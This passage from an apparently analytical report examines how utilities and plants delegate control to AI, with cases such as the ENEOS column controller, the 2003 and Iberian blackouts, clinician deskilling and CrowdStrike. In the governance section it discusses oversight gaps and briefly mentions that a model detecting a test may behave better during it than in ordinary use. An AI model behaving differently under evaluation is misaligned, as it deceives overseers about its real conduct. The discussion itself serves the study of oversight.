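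Even advice from a machine can limit what people can do later. If a model forecasts 2,000 MW more wind power than the turbines produce that evening, operators may have too few gas plants warmed up to cover the shortfall.

People have given more authority to the software that runs large batteries. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, decides when to charge or discharge a battery and bids its power into electricity markets, within limits that people set.

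The energy industry as a whole has been slow to adopt AI. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers experiments at the largest American grid operator, warns that AI's potential "will not be fully realized overnight." In 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) found the energy sector still struggling to adopt AI tools, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Larger figures are usually estimates of what AI could do, not measures of current use. For example, IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that AI could free up to 175,000 MW of extra capacity on existing power lines.

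The Bank of England has surveyed financial firms about what AI may do without approval, but nobody appears to have published a similar survey of utilities. The IEA has counted utilities by the kinds of AI they use, but this doesn't show how much the AI is allowed to do. A utility that uses AI to manage its power lines might have a program that draws charts or one that opens circuit breakers.

### A learned controller in a chemical plant

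The best-documented learned controller in industry runs one distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, formerly part of the chemical company JSR, and the column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers already ran much of the process, but they didn't work for this column because a sudden shower could cool the equipment, and staff wanted to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Operators therefore had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes.

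Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, used reinforcement learning to train a model on a simulator of an ENEOS chemical plant. Engineers sent the model back for more training if they could not explain its actions or saw no clear energy saving. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026). The model began moving the valves itself only after this review.

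In early 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days without anyone taking over. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023, and by 2026 it had been running for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 percent less steam than operators did when they controlled the level by hand, and that it stayed stable while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40°C over the year.

"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS. The model could choose settings only within fixed rules. The plant's existing alarms stayed active, and so did its interlocks, which block dangerous actions whatever the controller does. Operators could also switch the model off and go back to conventional control.

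These results come from the seller and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The 40 percent saving is relative to manual control, so a better conventional controller might have achieved part of it. The four years of production are more convincing, because ENEOS is unlikely to have kept a controller that spoiled its product. Still, this is only one distillation column, and companies rarely publicise the controllers they abandon.

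Yokogawa has since moved on to larger processes. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (October 2025) reported that several learned controllers were jointly running acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Early results showed the process using 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, though a detailed evaluation was still under way.

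Plants can also delegate less than this. Yokogawa (2022) describes one setup in which AI only suggests target values to operators, and another in which AI enters the values into a conventional controller, which then moves the valves.

### Data centres, warehouses and factories

Google made a similar change earlier in its data centres. In 2016 a learned model recommended cooling settings to staff. By 2018 it was choosing the settings itself every five minutes, partly because operators had found the recommendations too much work to carry out. The local control system checked each choice against fixed limits, and operators could take over at any time. Google reported energy savings of about 30 percent.

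Google and ENEOS both required human approval at first and later dropped it. This supports the premise that people delegate because the results are better, and suggests that step 2 may be hard to maintain when decisions come every few minutes. But both companies kept the limits and the off switch.

Warehouse operators have less reason to require human approval, because a robot that takes a poor route usually wastes only a few seconds. In July 2025, Amazon said it had deployed its millionth robot and that a new AI model for directing the fleet would cut travel time by 10 percent. In factories, machine-learning models inspect parts through cameras, and some systems automatically remove faulty ones. There are no good figures on how many factories or logistics companies let AI act without human approval.

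| Use | Step | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts and alarm tools for grid operators | Advises | Make the decision and carry it out |
| ENEOS column during its six-month review | Acts after approval | Enter each setting they accept |
| ENEOS column since 2022, Fadhili gas plant, Google's cooling | Acts within fixed limits | Set limits, monitor, and take over if necessary |
| No well-documented case in a grid or plant | Acts freely | |

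Most documented uses on the grid are therefore at step 1, and the best-known industrial controllers are at step 3. The published cases are too few, and too carefully chosen by the companies involved, to show what is typical.

### Rules on AI in industrial control

The fullest official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to:

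- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision;
- set thresholds at which a plant goes back to a system without AI;
- plan how to bypass or replace the AI if it fails.

They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

All of this is voluntary. According to a post on Energy Central, the binding security standards for control systems on the American grid contain nothing for or against AI, because the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important.

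CISA and its partners also warn that some industrial devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. They advise buyers to ask what the AI does and to insist on being able to turn it off. A plant that doesn't ask could move up the four steps by replacing a worn-out device, even if nobody there decided to delegate anything.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the American Midwest and Northeast and in Ontario lost power, and parts of the United States waited four days to get it back. A task force traced the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines. FirstEnergy's operators might still have contained the damage if they had known what was happening.

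At 2:14 p.m., the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an event. The computers kept collecting valid data, but operators relied on alarms to tell them which of a huge number of readings had changed. The system had no alarm for its own failure, so the lack of alarms made it seem that nothing was wrong.

At 2:41 the main server failed, and its software, including the stalled program, moved automatically to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later. The computers paged the technical staff, who restarted the main server by 3:08. They believed they had solved the problem and did not check with the operators, but the alarms were still frozen. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room understood that the system had failed.

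At 2:32, a neighbouring utility phoned about a brief fault on a major line. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm to match the report and dismissed it. Between 3:05 and 3:41, that line and two other major lines hit trees and shut down, although none was carrying more than its rated load. When an operator finally told the technical staff about the alarms at 3:42, they discussed a full restart, which turned out to be the only cure, but decided against it because the grid was already precarious and a restart would have left the operators with even less information.

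The regional coordinator should have provided a second check, but an analyst there had turned off the automatic timer on a program that analyses the grid every five minutes, forgotten to turn it back on, and gone to lunch. Just before 4:06 another major line failed in Ohio, and within about six minutes the Northeast's grid had broken into separate pieces.

The alarm program used no AI and had no authority over the grid. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the flaw that stalled it as buried in four million lines of code. FirstEnergy's operators could have acted at any time in the next hour and fifty minutes, but they didn't notice that the program had failed. Step 1 is therefore not safe in itself, because people can rely on advice so completely that they stop looking for trouble on their own.

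Failures in the new alarm tools could be harder to see, because a language model might keep producing sensible summaries while leaving out the one alarm that matters. A utility could insert a fake fault every ten minutes to check that the tool reports it. This test would have exposed FirstEnergy's frozen program before the first of the three lines shut down, but passing it would not prove that a language model could recognise a rare and unfamiliar fault.

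The task force's most important recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory, and Congress did so in 2005. Brown and Duguid expect society to respond in this way, though this response came after the disaster.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. None of the causes it lists involves AI.

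Earlier that day, power flows had begun to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations, but their measures also raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power only in proportion to their output, so they did not respond to the change in voltage. Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but did not do so effectively.

Operators could also lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. In Spain they switched these by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in use. They did not have time to connect the rest.

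From 12:32:57, three groups of generators totalling about 2,000 MW shut down within 20 seconds. Some had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco.

Relays in both countries cut off customers automatically, but this could not stop the collapse. Cutting demand helps when the frequency is too low. It also reduces the load on power lines, which raises the voltage, so it was the wrong remedy for this failure.

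Restoring power took much longer. Hydroelectric plants and the links with France and Morocco helped, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from ACER, the European Union's energy regulator. Operators also had to start power stations without outside electricity (a "black start") and then join the small areas they supplied into a working grid. Some first attempts failed. Power Peak Digest reports that Spain had eight such areas running by 3:30 p.m. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back just under 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's after about 15 and a half hours.

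The operators in Ohio had plenty of time but did not know they had to act, while those in Spain were already trying to control the voltage but could not switch equipment fast enough. The Spanish case is a good reason for more automation, though not necessarily for AI. A simple device that connected a reactor whenever the voltage passed a set level would have been faster than a person, and engineers could have tested it in advance.

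### What slows delegation

Industrial safety standards often require evidence that dangerous failures are extremely rare, and a learned controller's record can't easily provide it. For example, a controller that saves a plant $1 million a year but might cause a $500 million accident is worth using only if it adds less than a 1-in-500 chance of that accident each year. By a standard statistical rule, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 1,500 years of accident-free operation, or 15 years at 100 identical plants.

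Suppose independent interlocks stop 99 of every 100 dangerous errors. The plant could then tolerate one dangerous error by the controller every five years, and 15 error-free years would be enough to show that the controller met this standard. Four plants could supply that evidence in under four years. This helps explain why ENEOS could hand over control of the valves but kept the interlocks separate. The calculation fails if the controller can override the interlocks, or if both make the same mistake.

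CISA and its partners add that most international standards for AI suit office computing better than industrial equipment, and that auditors may not be able to trace an AI's decisions. Many plants also have old machines that do not produce data in standard formats, and some processes need faster responses than an AI system can give.

Unclear liability is another reason for caution. If an AI controller damages a plant, the plant's owner, the controller's maker and the company that installed it may blame one another. Fear of blame can also discourage human operators from acting. The task force on the 2003 blackout recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation if they cut power to customers under approved guidelines.

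### What speeds it up

Wind and solar output can change within minutes, and a grid with millions of batteries and rooftop panels has far more equipment to coordinate than one with a few hundred power stations. John Moura of NERC said that operators and generators now do things they were "never originally designed to do at this scale and pace" (American Public Power Association, 2026).

AI also makes the power grid harder to manage. In July 2024, data centres in Virginia using about 1,500 MW disconnected almost at once after a fault on a power line, leaving the grid with a sudden surplus of power. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a highest-level alert issued in May, calls for essential actions to address the risks from such computing loads.

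Staff shortages also encourage plants to hand decisions to machines. When ENEOS adopted its controller, the company's head of production technology called the retirement of experienced workers one of the industry's severe challenges. Rules and liability may delay a plant's decision to use AI, but they do not ease the shortage.

On present evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is spreading slowly in grid control rooms, where one mistake can affect millions of people. Their forecast that adoption will take decades looks too slow for individual industrial processes. The ENEOS project began in August 2020, and the model was moving the valves by January 2022. It took so little time because engineers had to show that the plant would stay safe if the model was wrong, rather than prove the model safe on its own. Showing the same for a whole grid is much harder.

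## Does dependence remove the power to switch back?

ENEOS can take its valves back from the AI at any time, because it kept a conventional controller and operators who know the column. The utility in the opening example also has an off switch, but nobody there could balance the grid after pressing it. A user can drift from ENEOS's position to the utility's in four ways:

- Staff lose skills they no longer use, or retire before passing them on.
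- Owners scrap older equipment and software to save the cost of maintaining them.
- Rivals that keep the machine take business from any company that gives it up.
- Other systems come to rely on the machine, so switching it off stops them too.

### A model of switching off

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, shows how the danger builds up:

loss from switching off = D · (1 − F) · L

Here D is the share of decisions that people have delegated, F is the fallback capacity, and L is the loss if all the work stopped. Suppose L is $1 billion. A utility that has delegated 30 percent of its decisions and could take back 90 percent of that work would lose 0.3 × 0.1 × $1 billion, or $30 million. A utility that has delegated 90 percent and could take back only 20 percent would lose 0.9 × 0.8 × $1 billion, or $720 million, which is 24 times as much.

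Suppose both utilities learn that their software is slowly ruining expensive transformers. The lightly dependent utility should withdraw the software once it expects more than $30 million of damage, while the heavily dependent one has reason to keep it until expected damage reaches $720 million. The second utility's managers may be just as careful and well informed, but their dependence makes it rational to tolerate more known harm. Kaczynski wrote that turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Under the formula, how harmful it would be depends on how dependent the operator is.

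Most of the gap between the two utilities comes from fallback capacity. Delegation is three times as high at the dependent utility, but the share of the machine's work that nobody could take over is eight times as high. If that utility had delegated 90 percent of its decisions and kept a fallback capacity of 90 percent, it would lose only 9 percent of L.

Lost skills and scrapped equipment reduce F, and other systems' reliance on the machine raises L. The formula leaves out the business a company would lose to rivals if it withdrew alone. Most of that loss would disappear if all the companies withdrew together.

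The formula also assumes that someone switches the machine off overnight. The dependent utility could instead spend two years retraining staff and repairing old equipment while the software kept running. If that raised F from 0.2 to 0.8, the loss would fall from $720 million to $180 million. A user who cannot switch back this week may therefore be able to do so in two years, as long as the harm is tolerable until then and somebody still knows how to rebuild what is missing.

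### How skills fade

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses chemical plants and similar processes to explain why people who supervise a machine make poor substitutes for it. An experienced operator who changes a setting by hand makes a few well-timed adjustments. After years of only watching, the same person may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the original fault or the correction is making the plant fluctuate. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong. That takes more skill than usual, and they are out of practice.

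Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing. In plants that people ran by hand, they often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from a machine in a hurry does not have that time. Watching more closely would not solve this, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens.

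Bainbridge also worried about what would happen when the first supervisors retired. They had run their plants by hand, so the new automatic systems were "riding on their skills," which later generations would not have. The paper draws on earlier studies and does not measure how quickly skills fade.

Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills fade much faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks that automation normally does for them, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Bainbridge's fear about physical skills looks too pessimistic for pilots, but the concern about knowing what is going on looks justified. Grid operators might likewise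 remember how to switch on a reactor but lose the ability to judge when to do it.

### Doctors who worked without their AI

The most direct evidence on skill loss from modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it only on some dates, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unassisted work before and after they got used to it.

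Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations without AI in the three months afterwards. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The AI may not have caused the drop in detection. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, so something else may have lowered detection whether or not they used AI. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free time to see patients from their waiting lists, so the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If doctors were hurrying, they would have found fewer adenomas either way. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,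 points out that the study did not report how long they spent looking.

The doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less focused when the software was off. If so, the problem was attention rather than lost ability, and doctors might recover quickly if a hospital gave up the software for good.

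*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent and then 36.3 percent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced group was no better or worse at the end than at the beginning.

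The Norwegian result makes a loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely, but a smaller loss is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to roughly 23 percent. The trial also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which an inattentive doctor may be most likely to miss. And the AI never helped the experienced doctors find more, so they may not have come to rely on it.

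AI can also teach. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, though the study included only six doctors.

### Learners, and people who trust the machine too much

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who never learned to do the work alone. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students and gave some of them AI help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than students without one, but 17 percent worse in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version of the chatbot that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm.

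Anthropic researchers found something similar in early 2026, when they had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who used AI scored 50 percent on a quiz about the library, and those who worked without it scored 67 percent. People in both experiments used the AI for only hours, so neither measures what happens over a career. But they support Bainbridge's worry about the next generation. A company could keep all its experienced staff and still eventually run short of people who can take over from the AI, because their replacements learned the work with its help.

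People who have the skill may also fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it conflicts with other evidence. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45 percent when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent.

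Some deference to automatic systems is reasonable. As Bainbridge observed, a company installs such a system because the system decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to judge its decisions. In the model of switching off, the operator withdraws the machine when the known harm grows too large. Automation bias leads operators to miss some of the harm, so people may keep a system that they would give up if they saw what it was doing.

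### When other systems depend on the first

Older systems often disappear because they no longer seem useful. In 2010 the US Coast Guard switched off Loran-C, a radio navigation network, because most ships and aircraft had moved to GPS satellite navigation. By then, phone networks and power grids also used GPS signals to keep time. In 2018 Congress passed a law calling for a new land-based backup for GPS.

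The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 shows that a fault in one system can stop much more than that system. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and starts early so that it can catch attacks before other programs load. The company released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update made the software look for a 21st input when it had only 20, which crashed the computer. The fault did not involve the software's AI models.

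CrowdStrike stopped the faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled millions of computers, as The Hacker News (2024) reports. Stopping the update did little for those computers. Many crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. About 99 percent of machines were back online on 29 July, ten days after the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

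Most customers kept the software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CrowdStrike retained over 97 percent of its subscription revenue from existing customers in the quarter that ended in October 2024, less than half a percentage point below the previous level. Contracts might explain the early figure, since many customers could not leave immediately. But CrowdStrike reported higher retention rates in the quarter to July 2026, after many of those contracts would have expired. Retention would be high if leaving were very difficult, but also if customers thought the product was good and the company had fixed the problem, so we can't tell from retention figures which explanation is right.

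### Removing Chinese AI models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, warned that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They also warned that removing such models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

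The chairmen's own foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), is less definite. It says that replacing AI models "can take months of work." It also says that removing foreign technology in general takes "years" and costs "billions", and its main example is telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

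A company that knows which models it uses may be able to replace them within months. The chairmen point to a harder problem, which is finding the models in the first place. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, and the buyers may never learn where it came from. The chairmen therefore recommend a list of the AI components in each product. But they also want the government to support American competitors to the Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress the Chinese models' risks.

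Open weights also protect users in one respect. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it if the supplier raises prices or goes out of business, which it could not do if the model ran only on the supplier's computers. It would still need the supplier for new versions, and the chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced ones.

Replacing a Chinese model with an American one would also leave just as many decisions with AI. Airbnb could change the model behind its customer service in a few months and still have no staff ready to answer the messages. A choice of suppliers lets people reject a particular AI system but doesn't give them the option of using none.

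### How Norsk Hydro went back to paper

A large company can return to manual work at short notice. Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees, discovered on 19 March 2019 that criminals had encrypted files on thousands of its computers and were demanding a ransom. The company shut down its network to stop the damage from spreading, and it refused to pay.

Briggs (2019) reports in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* that employees worked with pen and paper for the first few days after the attack, and that some plants switched their machines to manual operation. Retired workers who remembered the old paper system volunteered to come back. Hydro already had emergency plans for individual plants and for the whole company. Microsoft published this account and had helped with the recovery, so it had an interest in telling a success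 story, but Hydro's own production figures broadly support the account.

Fallback capacity varied widely within the company. A week after the attack, Norsk Hydro (2019) reported normal production of energy, alumina, primary metal and rolled products, though the last two needed more manual work than usual. The division that shapes aluminium into finished parts was running at only about half its normal capacity two days after the attack. At one week, three of its four units had reached 70 to 80 percent, but the fourth, which makes building systems, was almost at a standstill. Norsk Hydro reported that the three units were at around 90 percent by 5 April.

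Much of the difficulty was missing information, because workers who could run a press by hand still had to know what to make. Hydro's finance chief said the critical problem was finding customers' orders and the recipes for filling them (BusinessLIVE, 2019).

Norsk Hydro's *Cyber-attack on Hydro* puts the total cost at about 800 million kroner, or roughly $90 million at the time. The company survived, so by this report's definition it used its computers heavily without being dependent on them. The case also shows that fallback capacity can grow as people improvise, although engineers were restoring computers at the same time, so manual work does not explain the whole recovery.

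Hydro had two advantages that a heavy user of AI might lack. Its computers mostly stored and passed on information, while people still understood how to make aluminium. It could also call on retired workers who had done the job without computers. A plant that had left its decisions to AI for thirty years would have no such workers.

### The price of a way back

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too risky. If a utility's 40 control-room operators each spent one shift in ten on such drills, it would need four or five more operators to cover the lost shifts. At $150,000 a year each, they would cost about $670,000 a year. Airlines already pay for this kind of practice because regulators require pilots to return to the simulator regularly. A good simulator costs millions of dollars, but thousands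 of pilots who fly the same type of aircraft can share it, while a utility with unique software would have to pay for its own.

Drills have two limits. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses. Drills also can preserve only work that people can do. The utility in the earlier example would need 225 engineers just to check its software's decisions, and a grid with millions of batteries could be too complex for any number of people to manage.

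For such systems, the realistic fallback is a simpler machine. A utility could keep a program with fixed rules that charges batteries at set hours and holds more power stations in reserve. This would waste fuel, but engineers could understand the program and test it in advance. It could also respond as fast as the grid needs, which extra staff could not. The utility would have to update the program whenever the grid changed and use it on the live grid from time to time. Otherwise, it might be useless when needed. Forgotten code can also be dangerous, as Knight Capital's was.

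The formula gives a rough idea of what such spare capacity is worth. With L at $1 billion and D at 0.9, raising F from 0.2 to 0.6 saves $360 million each time someone has to switch the AI off. If the utility expects that to happen once in 50 years, it should be willing to pay about $7 million a year for the capacity, so a backup that cost $20 million a year would look like a waste of money.

That calculation counts only the utility's own losses. If a blackout cost its customers ten times as much, the backup would be worth more than $70 million a year to the utility and its customers combined. Companies left to themselves will therefore tend to keep too little backup, particularly if their competitors keep none. Grid operators already deal with a similar problem by holding enough generation in reserve to survive the sudden loss of a large power station, and customers pay for it in their bills.

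Staged rollback is much cheaper. Since the 2024 outage, CrowdStrike has sent updates of this kind to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, and it can return to the previous version if something goes wrong. If it had sent the faulty update to 1 percent of the machines and waited, the other 99 percent would have kept working. Staging delays updates, which matters for security software because attackers can use the time. The same procedure works for a thousand computers or ten million.

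Releasing an update in stages catches only faults that appear quickly. A lending model that charges some borrowers slightly too much could pass every stage. Rollback also restores only the previous version of the system and doesn't bring back the people who did the work before the system existed. After ten years of updates, a bank might be able to return to last month's model within minutes but have no way to make loans without a model.

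Backups that work for one company may also fail when many companies need them at once. Hydro could bring in outside experts because few other companies were under attack that week. In July 2024, organisations worldwide needed technicians on the same morning. If ten utilities each count on hiring the same 50 retired engineers, each can truthfully report a high fallback capacity. But a fault in software that all ten use would leave most of them without that capacity.

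## Can people govern systems they do not understand?

People can govern systems that no single person fully understands. The engineers who design an airliner's wings, for example, could not repair its radios or rewrite its flight software. Nobody fully understands a national economy either, yet central banks steer one. AI may be harder to govern because it could become more capable than its overseers, and because developers replace it every few months.

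### What works for aircraft and economies

Aviation regulators test each new design against requirements they wrote in advance. For example, a failure that would destroy a large airliner should happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Specialists check the parts they understand. Manufacturers and airlines also have reason to look for faults, because after a crash they pay damages and lose customers.

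These methods failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both times, faulty sensor readings had led its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The American regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing employees, and some of the regulator's key officials didn't know how much control Boeing had given the software. Still, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. They could do that because airlines had other aircraft to fly.

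Central banks manage with even less understanding. Their staff cannot predict what millions of households will buy, but they can raise interest rates, watch inflation for a year or two and adjust. This works because the economy's whole structure rarely changes between decisions.

Testing should still work for very capable AI wherever people can check a result more easily than they can produce it. Someone who could never design a better battery can still measure how long one lasts. But tests take time, and if a company needs three months to test a system that it replaces every three months, it gets the results only as it retires that system. A model that detects a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use.

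Liability and financial incentives act on the people who build and use AI, so they work even when no one understands the system. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth. A company worth $10 billion whose software caused a $500 billion disaster would bear at most 2 percent of the cost. Division of labour depends on specialists who have learned different things and can catch one another's mistakes, so it works less well with ten copies of the same model, which have all learned the same things.

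All of these methods become harder to apply as systems change faster. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Better tools do not necessarily close the gap, because a company may decide that using them costs too much. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), which makes a proposal but does not test it, argues that governance keeps up only if the cost of checking each change falls as changes become more frequent. If a utility went from one software update a month to one a day, the same engineers would have to check each update in about a thirtieth of the time or let some through unchecked. The proposal is to automate routine checks and save people's attention for decisions, which are much rarer than changes.

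### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a general limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby's law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, where no single response has the same effect on two disturbances,

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

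Suppose a power grid can suffer 12 kinds of fault, each with its own remedy, and an operator has only four controls. Even if the operator uses them perfectly, the faults will lead to at least three different outcomes, only one of which can be normal service. The operator needs all 12 remedies to restore normal service every time.

Under Ashby's law, a regulator needs responses only to disturbances that change something people care about, and can ignore the rest of a machine's complexity. People may therefore be able to regulate a superhuman machine even though their responses are few and slow. A stock exchange, for example, can pause trading for five seconds whatever made prices fall, because a short closure is acceptable in every case. A utility cannot respond to every fault by switching off the grid, so it needs a separate remedy for each. Ashby's law is therefore a much tighter limit on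 people's control of systems that they cannot stop without unacceptable harm.

A utility can stay within the limit in two ways. It can reduce what its software can do, for instance by fixing the range of settings the software may choose. It can also get help to increase the number of responses it has available, and Ashby expected people to use machines to amplify their powers of regulation. A second AI that reviews the first would provide such help, though people would then have to govern the reviewer as well.

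### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more pessimistic account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The book is about systems whose parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned, and where events unfold too fast for anyone to step in. In such a system, small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster even if every part is well made and the staff are competent. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, though they may be rare. Extra safety devices can make them more likely by adding connections between parts. The flash crash of 2010, in which each trading program followed its own rules, fits this description well.

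Aviation is the best counterexample to Perrow's theory. He classed aircraft as both complex and tightly linked, the combination he considered dangerous, yet fatal airline accidents have become extremely rare. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants that had run for years with few serious accidents. They credited that record to constant training, overlapping checks and a habit of reporting small errors. Perrow offered no way to measure how complex or tightly linked a system is, so it is hard to say what safety record would disprove his theory. The theory is more useful as a guide to where accidents are likely than as a prediction that they cannot be prevented.

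AI agents that react to one another within seconds would link many systems more tightly. People can loosen these links with trading pauses, spare generating capacity and staged updates, though all of these cost money or take time.

### A proof that no checker can judge every program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, a paper that a journal published in 2021, prove that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will harm people. They build on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The argument runs as follows:

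1. Suppose someone had a perfect checker, which could say whether any program would harm people.
2. Take any program T. Write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches its second part.
4. By judging the new program, the checker would reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that nothing can do this for every T, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

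The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single checker can always give the right answer about every possible program. A utility doesn't need such a checker. It could use one that answers either "safe" or "don't know" and run only the programs marked safe. The checker would reject some harmless programs, and developers would learn to write programs it could approve. Building inspectors do much the same. They cannot calculate whether every conceivable structure will stand, so they approve designs that follow methods they know how to check.

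One of the paper's own examples shows that people can solve particular cases even when the theorem rules out a general method. A "busy beaver" is the machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all simple machines of a given size. No procedure can find it for every size. In 2016, mathematicians still could not say whether about 40 machines with five internal states would ever stop. By 2024, volunteers had settled every five-state case, and a computer had checked their proof. They still have not settled some six-state machines, so the difficulty grows very fast even for tiny programs.

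Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that this would not help with a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take in the state of the whole world. That is a strong objection to proving that such an AI is harmless, but engineers can still check the equipment around it. At the ENEOS plant, for example, separate interlocks meant that engineers did not have to predict every choice the AI might make. This approach is much weaker for an AI that advises a government, because the harm would come from what people did with the advice, which no interlock can test.

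### Can a weaker judge oversee a stronger system?

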